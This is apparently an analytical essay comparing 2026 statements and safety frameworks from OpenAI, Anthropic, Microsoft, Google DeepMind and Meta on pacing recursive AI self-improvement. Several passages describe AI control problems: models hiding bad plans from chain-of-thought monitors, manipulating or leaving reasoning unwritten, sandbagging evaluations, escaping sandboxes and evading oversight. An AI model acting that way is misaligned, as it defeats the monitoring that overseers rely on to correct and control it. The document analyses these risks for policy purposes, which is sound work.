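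IFP, a policy institute that has published recommendations on automated AI research, reads the letter as a request to build capacity rather than to slow down now. It suggests that the United States and China jointly prepare guidelines and ways to verify compliance. Clark (2026), who co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, approves of such proposals in his newsletter, *Import AI 468*. He compares them to giving a vehicle pedals and sensors before a crisis, so that the industry could change course or slow down during one.

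### What the extra time would be for

In *An Alien Mind*, which OpenAI published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) expects the current speed of progress to last into recursive self-improvement, and says this calls for "extreme caution". He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety bars.

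His main technical worry is about monitoring, for which OpenAI relies on reading its models' chain of thought. In training, OpenAI rewards good results and tries not to reward or penalize the written reasoning. A model that isn't rewarded for how its reasoning looks has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there, so a supervisor who reads the reasoning can catch the plan.

Pachocki says that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other agents and software tools, and the lab has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. And they can do more without writing any reasoning down, which is also a problem for Microsoft's draft Code, because requiring a model to write its thoughts in plain language doesn't reveal the thoughts it leaves unwritten.

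Pachocki does not want OpenAI to stop working towards RSI. He writes that OpenAI steers its research towards RSI because "it is the only way to remain at the frontier", and in the next paragraph that greatly accelerating research may not be the right thing for the field to do collectively. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a system that would set its own research questions with less human supervision. Pachocki says people must remain part of the improvement process, but this system would take over choosing the questions, which is one of the main things people still do.

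Pachocki thinks the AI race is going too fast but still intends to take part in it. He says OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", a promise that would be valuable if somebody defined "as needed". For other companies, he wants governments to turn voluntary safety policies into mandatory safety bars, which auditors, agencies or international bodies would enforce.

Six days later, Amodei (2026) published his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI helps to build the next generation of AI. He calls this recursive self-improvement (RSI), says it has started to happen across the industry, and writes that developers must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". He is using the term loosely. RSI in Anthropic's strict sense hadn't started, so "if at all" can't be a refusal of what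 Anthropic was already doing. At most, Amodei was leaving himself room to refuse the fully autonomous version later. His other reason for slowing down was the Hugging Face break-in, which he thought a more capable swarm could repeat on a catastrophic scale within 6–12 months.

He proposed three steps:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators continuous access like that of employees, so that the evaluators can check safety practices and report incidents. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* says the evaluators could publish their findings independently, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security.
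2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments may have to relax antitrust law, which can treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as collusion.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and check that they comply.

Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access, and would do so whatever its rivals did. The evaluators could help supply the checking that Anthropic said in June a mutual slowdown would need, though they don't slow anything down themselves. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei's condition for the international step was that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. He wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

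The two men disagree about what a slowdown would achieve, and I think this matters more than their difference in tone. Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about how a dangerous agent behaves from models that weak. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and says an extra year or two studying them could greatly reduce the risk. NDTV Profit reports that he would use the time for better operations, alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing.

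Pachocki thinks safety progress is much more closely tied to capability. His examples are training on human feedback, which made the early assistants usable, and chain-of-thought monitoring, which became possible only once models could reason in writing. If the next important safety method also needs a stronger model, a lab that stops building stronger models will delay that method too. He also thinks defenders will need powerful AI against other people's AI, and calls this the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly.

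Both could be partly right. But Pachocki's examples show only that some capability advances opened up safety research, and OpenAI has had reasoning models for years without finishing the research they opened up. He says himself that monitoring is getting harder as models improve. That seems to support Amodei, at least for now. *(An Alien Mind* ends up recommending a combination of steering and slowing, so the practical gap between the two is narrower than the argument.)

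### Who agreed, and with what

Altman responded on the day Amodei's essay came out. He wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators with employee-like access (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). xAI founder Elon Musk posted "Dario is right." Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also names Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as a supporter.

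Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman accepted the general idea and one specific step, the one that doesn't require anyone to slow down. Musk accepted no specific step. He soon added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

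Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in mid-September that the industry as a whole doesn't need to slow down, and cited Meta's own delay of a model over safety concerns. On that view, each company can hold back when it sees a problem. Most of these speakers were asking Trump's government for help, but he also refused to slow down. Alberto quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins".

In October, Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The article expressed doubt that the frontier developers could agree on how to pace the technology together. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly backing quite different approaches to pacing.

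### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a proposed law with five principles, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants the industry to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period.

His language about full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement, was the strongest he had used. He called it "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He added that present systems can't do it yet but may be able to soon. In June, Anthropic had discussed it as a future that might bring great benefits.

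The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. During that time a company couldn't use a newly trained frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models, with a narrow exception for safety and alignment work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

The rest of the outline would support the limit. According to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026), companies would have to assess risks during training and internal use as well as before release, and government agencies or licensed bodies would test models. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and authorities could stop the training or use of a model that was too capable for its safeguards. Covering internal use improves on Amodei's June proposal, because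 a self-improvement loop runs entirely inside the lab.

Before Congress acted, Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei said no safety incident prompted the delay.

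A fixed wait between models slows a self-improvement loop more the faster the loop runs, which is desirable in a mechanism meant to control it. If a lab produces a better model every 120 days and immediately sets each one to work on the next, adding a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 12%, to 134 days, and adding a 90-day wait lengthens it by 75%, to 210 days. If automation has cut the cycle to 14 days before any wait is added, a 14-day wait doubles it.

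A wait of *W* days also means that the newest model can build its successor at most 365/*W* times a year, which is 26 times for a 14-day wait, 6 for 60 days and 4 for 90 days. This is the closest any of these developers has come to setting a numerical limit on self-improvement cycles. But it doesn't limit how much better each generation is, and the previous model can continue capability research while the new one waits.

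Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks that even a 14-day wait would effectively limit the recursive part of RSI. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of RSI from the level of capability that worries him, so the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

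Häggström is right that 12 weeks isn't much. On the same assumption, though, six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, roughly the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September would greatly reduce the risk. His proposed law would therefore provide about as much delay as he says the world needs, while his company's voluntary rule would provide less than a quarter of it. Anthropic may lengthen its wait later, and since Amodei argues that the wait protects everyone from losing control, he could say at what point it would do so.

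Other critics object to the law itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, argues that Amodei worries about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would control it, and that established labs would end up writing the rules. This is a fair worry about any licensing system, but it applies less to the waiting period, a fixed rule that a small agency could administer. The waiting period also burdens the leading labs most, because it applies only to models that advance the frontier. By contrast, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

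### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay a few hours after Amodei's. They argue for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. They also want labs to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), they would rather go without superintelligence than lose human control of the future by building it, and they ask every frontier lab to commit to the same.

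This is the closest OpenAI has come to a disavowal, but the company would be giving up only one way of building superintelligence. As Landymore (2026) notes in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, the authors also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They don't mention any kind of research automation that they would refuse to do. Their limits would also rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, so self-improvement would be limited at any given time but might have no permanent bound.

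To measure the thresholds, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with *perplexity*, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one word (or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to what comes next. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better, and OpenAI calls the measure its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

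Perplexity has an advantage for this purpose because a lab can keep the passage fixed while the models change, so a self-improving system can't raise its score by choosing an easier test. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports Pachocki's admission that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness is serious because a lab could make its agents much better at AI research through further training on top of the same base model, and perplexity might hardly reflect the improvement. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from the company's internal code.

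OpenAI proposes that the labs agree on these standards among themselves. Diario TI, relying partly on The Next Web, notes that the essay gives governments no specific role and doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. In September, Pachocki had wanted mandatory bars with outside enforcement. The November essay would require less of both governments and OpenAI, though OpenAI promised to publish its perplexity figures despite their value to competitors.

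As Reece notes, Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are more concerned with how much smarter than people it becomes. Only Amodei's waiting period acts directly on the self-improvement loop. OpenAI's limit would allow a closed loop to run at any speed below the threshold, as long as the lab could still monitor it. The essay proposes that the first threshold focus on monitoring, an ability Pachocki says OpenAI is losing.

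### Which statements promise something

Few of these speakers reject unbounded recursive self-improvement outright. The table sorts the main positions by the action each speaker proposes and includes Suleyman's for comparison.

| Kind | Speaker and date | Claim | Condition | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disavowal | Suleyman, 2025 | Avoid unbounded, totally autonomous systems | None | The whole industry |
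| Disavowal | Amodei, November 2026 | No company should pursue full RSI | None | Congress; Anthropic, with a 14-day wait |
| Conditional slowdown | OpenAI, November 2025 | The field might have to slow | Systems capable of RSI get closer | Labs and several governments |
| Conditional slowdown | Anthropic, June 2026 | Anthropic expects it would slow or pause | Rivals do so verifiably | Labs in several countries |
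| Conditional slowdown | Staff letter, July 2026 | Develop tools to pace automated AI development | The tools are for use if needed | The US government |
| Conditional slowdown | Pachocki, September 2026 | Labs should slow voluntarily | Until shared safety bars exist | Labs and governments |
| Conditional slowdown | Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Limit how far AI surpasses people | Limits rise with safety and human ability | Frontier labs |
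| No slowdown needed | Zuckerberg, September 2026 | The industry needn't slow as a whole | None | Each company for itself |

The positions of Hassabis and Musk are less clear. Both supported Amodei's call in September, but Musk then predicted that research wouldn't slow. That month, Google employee Logan Kilpatrick said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". His remark, which Freedom Bunker repeats, doesn't clarify Google's position.

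Amodei's rejection of full recursive self-improvement is the strongest disavowal because Anthropic attached a rule to it. The rule takes effect when a model finishes training and forbids a specific act, so an employee can tell whether someone has broken it by, for example, using the new model for capability research on its tenth day. But Anthropic decides whether a model "advances the frontier" and whether a project counts as safety work, so a loose interpretation of either phrase could make the rule ineffective. The rule is a small burden today and would become a larger one if self-improvement sped up.

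Amodei says that no company should let a model build its successor without human involvement, but Anthropic's rule only bars the model from starting for two weeks. After that, an agent could choose the research goal, run the experiments and approve the next model without breaking the rule. People at Anthropic would surely be involved in practice, but the rule doesn't require it. A second rule could, by having a named person choose the goals and approve each training run.

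Outside evaluators could check the wait if they can see what the new model is working on. METR was already doing that kind of work at Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes the commitment to embedded evaluators but doubts that either Anthropic or OpenAI has given them the full employee-like access it promised, because the companies also have secrets to protect.

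Anthropic's June pledge is the strongest of the conditional statements, because Anthropic said what it would do itself and named an event that others could observe. The pledge does worse on the remaining tests. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify who adjudicates, but did not propose anyone. The pledge did not require the company to give anything up when it was made, and won't until the checking system exists. The logic is also flawed, because if every lab promises to slow down once the others have, they can all keep their promises forever without any of them slowing down.

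In November, Amodei added a condition for stopping that doesn't depend on rivals. He believes that people can build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic had by then dropped an earlier written pledge to pause. As thezvi objects, Amodei doesn't explain why he is confident that Anthropic would notice it was wrong and then stop. A company whose whole purpose rests on a belief is not the ideal judge of when to abandon it, and an outside measure of failure would make the promise much more useful.

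Zuckerberg makes no promise, so the tests mostly don't apply to his position. It does rest on the claim that companies hold back when they should, which people can examine. Meta's delay of a product launch is some evidence for that claim, but a company can still use an unreleased model internally to help build the next one. Musk's suggestion of keeping new capabilities from the public has the same limitation.

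## What the companies' written safety rules say about self-improvement

Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait as an experiment in November 2026, but the leading developers have had more formal rules for years. In a frontier safety framework, a company lists dangerous capabilities, sets levels for each one and promises specific safeguards for models that reach each level. Most of these frameworks treat the ability to do AI research as a dangerous capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ask how much a model speeds up research, while Microsoft mainly asks which tasks a model can finish alone. Meta's 2025 framework left AI research out.

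### OpenAI's duty to halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, and sets two levels for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High in self-improvement when its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024.

OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two signs is enough. The first, meant as an early warning, is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The second is that the model causes a generational improvement, such as the step between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and could keep this up for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the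 shortened time, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

The speed test applies whether people or models do the work. OpenAI would reach the Critical threshold if it moved five times as fast as in 2024, even if people still chose every goal and approved every model. A ban on closed loops would not cover that case.

When a model reaches High in self-improvement, OpenAI must protect it with stronger security controls, which mostly guard against theft and tampering. A model that reaches High in any area also needs a report on safeguards against misalignment. If a model reaches Critical in self-improvement, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Of the five companies' frameworks, OpenAI's has the most explicit duty to stop development over self-improvement.

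The word "specified" weakens the rule because, read literally, the halt could end once somebody had written down a Critical standard. OpenAI hasn't described one, and its appendix of example safeguards covers only High. A separate rule requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while a Critical model is still in development, so OpenAI would also have to build them, though it decides what is sufficient.

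The only precedent for the Critical level is in cybersecurity. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought the models behind the Hugging Face break-in might already have taken OpenAI past its own red lines. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that another model, GPT-6 Astra, might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on the models the company intended to deploy. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run. Smaller runs continued, and work that met new security requirements could resume. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that access to its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities would be more limited.

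"Halt further development" therefore meant something like "suspend the work that isn't yet secure enough". That is a reasonable response to a model that might hack its way out of a sandbox, but it would be a poor response to self-improvement, because a perfectly secure lab can still improve its models faster than it can understand them.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, when Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the document dated back to 2023. Astra's September release used the 2025 definitions. In November OpenAI published further safeguards for research, internal deployment and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), models will be trained offline, and OpenAI must be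 able to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This would be useful in a self-improvement loop if someone gave the order.

### Testing for High, and deciding

OpenAI used five tests of self-improvement for Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In one, the model looks for the cause of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 and is below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High. The other tests ask a model to:

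- write fast code for OpenAI's own hardware;
- improve the training of a small language model using one graphics processor;
- choose data and methods for further training of an existing model;
- compete in data science contests.

OpenAI concluded that Astra did not reach High in self-improvement, although it reached Critical in cybersecurity.

The tests measure something different from what the thresholds describe. High depends on how much a model helps the researchers, and the second sign of Critical depends on how fast the whole lab moves. A model that missed a fifth of the bugs could still double a lab's pace if people quickly noticed its mistakes. Another could find every bug but hardly speed the lab up, because a shortage of computing power was delaying the lab's experiments. OpenAI can also use "holistic judgment", which lets it correct for such cases but makes its decisions hard for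 anyone else to predict.

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the Critical level for coming too late, relying on signs that OpenAI can't measure and having an escape hatch. It proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body finds that a model's 50% time horizon has reached two months, meaning that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. METR already measures time horizons, and a good researcher needs roughly two months to write a paper for a leading AI conference.

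I think the proposal improves on "superhuman research-scientist agent", which two honest evaluators could easily apply differently. It would be expensive to test, though, because evaluators would need many tasks that take skilled people about two months each, and would need to know roughly how long people really take. A lab whose models improve every few weeks might be well past the limit before the evaluators finished.

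The same post also notes that outside bodies test OpenAI's models for biological and cyber risks and for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), but not for self-improvement, where OpenAI certifies the result itself.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. He also appoints the group's members and chair, and OpenAI states that the group can't "filibuster", so he may act without it. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The board is the only body in the process with formal power over management, but the framework doesn't require its approval beforehand.

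OpenAI's framework covers important agents that the company deploys only internally if they substantially advance the frontier. Its Critical rules apply during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. This coverage matters for self-improvement because a company may never sell its best research agent.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers externally deployed models and, only "in some cases," internal ones, for risks that come from getting around oversight. It lists self-improvement as one cause of loss of control, a risk it divides into three tiers. In the highest tier, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control. None of the tiers includes a figure for research speed or a duty to halt.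 The document is therefore vaguer about stopping than OpenAI's voluntary framework, which contains the company's clearest promise to do so.

### Microsoft's levels of autonomy

Microsoft's February 2026 Frontier Governance Framework puts AI research in a category called advanced autonomy, which has four risk levels. A low-risk model completes a few basic tasks that take a person less than an hour. A medium-risk model handles a few hours of work but needs a person to correct complex errors. A high-risk model finishes several days' worth of general work alone, or the vast majority of coding tasks at an expert's level. A critical-risk model can carry out the whole process of AI research by itself, far more cheaply than people could, which speeds up the research enormously.

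Microsoft first screens its most advanced models on benchmarks of six general abilities, including planning and software engineering. It does this during pretraining, after pretraining, after later training and before deployment, then at least every six months. A model that looks strong gets a deeper assessment, in which testers fine-tune it or connect it to other tools to bring out its full ability. Internal experts who are independent of the development team decide whether to involve outsiders.

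High and critical risk ratings have the same consequence, "further review and mitigations required". Microsoft must reduce the risk to low or medium before deployment. This makes sense for weapons, because Microsoft can train a model to refuse questions about them, but much less sense for AI research, because a model that refused to do it would be useless for building AI. Microsoft's other listed measures, such as user documentation, abuse monitoring and gradual release, mostly concern customers. The framework doesn't explain how Microsoft could reduce the risk of a fully automated research lab to medium.

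However, Microsoft also promises that if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, "we will pause development and deployment" until it can. The promise covers every dangerous capability in the framework, including autonomy. It is firmer than any of Suleyman's earlier statements about self-improvement because it commits Microsoft itself to stop and sets a condition for restarting. It also resembles his November 2026 principle that developers shouldn't build what they can't align.

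The framework matches his red lines less well in other respects. Suleyman rejected unbounded, totally autonomous systems, but under Microsoft's rules full automation of AI research is a risk to review and reduce. The rules don't limit cycles of improvement or require a person to approve the training of a successor. They do protect against an autonomous system that proves unmanageable, if Microsoft recognises it in time.

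The framework's weak point is recognising when control is being lost. Microsoft added loss of control to the framework in February but set no threshold for it, and the company is still researching how to test for it and how much risk to accept. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) lists the update among the company's steps to manage emerging risks. The update is a start, but Suleyman has been warning about this risk for more than a year.

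The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on whether to deploy a model. Microsoft doesn't specify whether deployment includes use by its own researchers. It screens other companies' models only if it fine-tunes them substantially, normally with more than a third of the computing power used for the original. Microsoft could therefore use an unmodified OpenAI research agent without screening it under this framework. The framework would cover a model built with that agent, but not the process of building it.

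### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Its test for AI research is whether a model could compress two years of progress into one, measured against the average pace from 2018 to 2024. This twofold threshold is much lower than the fivefold one in OpenAI's speed test. Both tests concern AI progress as a whole, which no single benchmark measures, so they depend heavily on judgement.

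Crossing the threshold no longer requires Anthropic to stop. Its main duties are to publish Risk Reports, which describe how dangerous its models are and what it is doing about the risks, and to set safety goals in a public roadmap. The reports also cover models used internally. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the main decisions.

In the first version of its safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Under the third version, it would delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone while competitors were racing ahead. Chris Painter of METR said in the same article that the change showed that safety methods were not keeping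 pace with the models. He worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, without any single moment that raised an alarm.

Kaplan's argument has some force, since a careful lab that stops may leave the frontier to careless ones. But Painter's objection holds even if Kaplan is right. Anthropic could have dropped the automatic pause but kept a fixed point at which it would announce that its safeguards were no longer adequate. An announcement wouldn't give a rival the lead, and it would let governments know when to act, which Anthropic says it wants them to do.

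The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets two levels for machine learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that is improving AI, at a comparable cost. Both levels call for stronger protection against theft of the model, with the stronger protection at the automation level, but neither requires Google to halt. Before release and before large-scale internal use, Google also reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and its internal governance bodies decide whether to accept it.

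This rule covers internal use, so it is better designed to address self-improvement than rules that apply only at release. But it gives no figure for "substantially", so a team that wanted to avoid the safety case could easily argue over what the word means.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of 2025 covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised to stop development if a model posed a critical risk in those areas, but set no threshold for AI research. A model could have automated all of Meta's AI research without crossing any threshold, as long as it was no better at hacking or making weapons. Meta has since added loss of control to its rules, which might indirectly cover some self-improving systems.

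### A model that speeds research up 1.8 times

Each company's framework leads to a different result in the following case. Suppose a new model makes a lab's research run 1.8 times as fast as normal for two months, so the lab makes 3.6 months' progress in that time. People still choose the goals and approve the next model. Every framework currently defines the normal pace as that of 2024.

| Company | What counts | Result | What the company must do |
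|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: help equal to a good engineering assistant for every researcher. Critical: five times the 2024 pace, for several months | High, probably. Critical, no | Strengthen security and report on misalignment safeguards |
| Anthropic | Two years' progress in one | Just below the line | Nothing beyond its regular reports |
| Google DeepMind | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | Probably reached | Strengthen security and make a safety case for large-scale internal use |
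| Microsoft | Tasks the model completes alone | Probably high, depending on the tasks | Review the model and reduce the risk before deployment |
| Meta, 2025 rules | No test for AI research | Not reached | Nothing |

None of these frameworks would require the lab to stop. At OpenAI, the result depends on whether a 1.8-fold gain is equivalent to giving everybody a good assistant, which the framework doesn't specify. Astra's card suggests that OpenAI would look at test scores first, so a model that speeds up research this much might still not count as High.

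The result comes closest to Anthropic's threshold. If the pace lasted a year, the lab would make 21.6 months' progress, and the threshold is 24. The result also depends on the baseline. If earlier models had already made research 1.5 times as fast as normal, the new model would bring the total to 2.7 times, well over Anthropic's threshold but only about half of OpenAI's. A company therefore has to say whether it counts the contribution of one model or of all its models together. OpenAI's wording, a model "causing" an improvement, seems to refer to one model. In that case, a lab could speed up tenfold through a series of modest models and never reach Critical on speed.

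OpenAI's rule requires the fivefold speed to last several months, and that is a bigger problem than the fivefold threshold itself. Suppose a generation takes 20 weeks at the 2024 pace, a lab has a model that multiplies that pace by 1.8, and each new model multiplies it by 1.8 again. The lab would need about 11 weeks to build the second model and, at 3.24 times the 2024 pace, about 6 weeks to build the third. The third would raise the pace to 5.8 times, so the lab would pass the Critical speed about four months after it had the first model. If it then had to keep up that speed for three months before the rule applied, it could build almost four more generations. These assumptions are invented, and a shortage of computing power could easily slow everything down, but the rule is meant for the case in which nothing does. The other sign of Critical, the superhuman research agent, would therefore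 have to trigger the halt first, but the rule sets no numerical threshold for it.

OpenAI could fix this easily by making the halt depend on a forecast. It already promises extra safeguards during development for models that it forecasts to reach Critical. If the halt applied as soon as OpenAI expected a fivefold pace, the lab in the example could stop with its second model.

### When a rival has no safeguards

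OpenAI has a clause for the case in which another developer builds or releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, provided that:

- it can rigorously confirm what the rival has done;
- lowering them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to prove this.

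The usual argument for such a clause is that refusing to help a terrorist does little good if he can get the same help elsewhere. That is plausible for weapons but weak for self-improvement, because a second lab that loses control of its models causes a second disaster, whatever the first lab has done. If OpenAI takes the second condition seriously, it should almost never be able to use the clause for self-improvement. I would exclude self-improvement from the clause.

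Confirming the facts would also be difficult. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. A company in that position can't rigorously confirm much about a rival's unreleased research agent. The shared standards they propose would help, but the clause is already in effect without them.

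The last condition keeps labs from repeatedly undercutting each other's safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 9 out of 10 and a careless rival's rated 4, OpenAI could drop to 5. A third lab at 8 with the same clause could drop too, but both would have to stay above 4. Without a careless rival, two labs with the clause couldn't push each other to lower their safeguards, because each would have to stay above the other. Still, the least careful developer would determine how far the others could drop, and they could move toward its level one at a time.

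Anthropic would delay only if it had a significant lead, so it could keep going even if its closest competitor had excellent safeguards. OpenAI's escape clause at least requires a rival to have behaved badly. If two labs with Anthropic's rule were level, neither would have to delay, however dangerous both thought their models were.

Google DeepMind takes a broader position than OpenAI, with nothing like OpenAI's four conditions. It describes some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good if only one company adopts them, and says its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. This argument is strongest for security against theft, since a thief can steal from the least protected lab. It doesn't justify skipping a safety case for internal use, because a safety case reduces a company's own risk even if no one else makes one.

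Microsoft has no explicit exception for rivals, but it can reach a similar result when it rates a model. It considers how much ability the model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a rival published a strong research agent, a Microsoft model with the same ability would add little and might get a lower rating. Microsoft's executives also weigh a model's marginal benefits against the remaining risk before approving it. Neither step requires Microsoft to prove anything about the rival's safeguards or to tell the public that it has relaxed a rule.

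A company can also change the threshold. OpenAI reviews its framework at least once a year, and the chief executive again has the final say. At Microsoft, the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes before the company adopts them, and the company has up to 30 days after adoption to publish the important ones. Microsoft could raise its threshold for AI research, approve a model under the new threshold and tell the public a few weeks later.

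## What the companies did while making these statements

Over one weekend in September 2026, OpenAI published an account of how much its agents were speeding up its research and an essay in which its chief scientist hoped the industry would slow down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported the two together. OpenAI's safety framework did not require it to choose between speeding up and slowing down, because OpenAI had concluded that its best model was below both of the framework's self-improvement levels. When the rules leave this much to the companies, their actions are the best evidence of where they would stop.

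### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Altman set deadlines for OpenAI to build an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the first deadline. OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The researcher planned for 2028 would also work under human supervision, on alignment as well as on better models. OpenAI's stated goal is therefore human-directed research automation rather than a closed loop.

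OpenAI supports its claim with internal measurements. None of them has a threshold for intern-level performance, so readers have to judge whether the figures show it.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI counts a workday as eight hours, so if ten researchers each work one day, their agents run for about 248 hours. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the people's. The figure measures only how long agents run, so six hours spent on a hopeless idea count as much as six hours spent finding a better training method. eWeek interprets the figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers the agents could replace.

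The spending figures have the same weakness. At the start of the year, the median researcher by agent use used agents only modestly. By mid-August, that researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter in August was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI acknowledges that its computing power grew a lot over the same period, so agents can't account for all of these increases.

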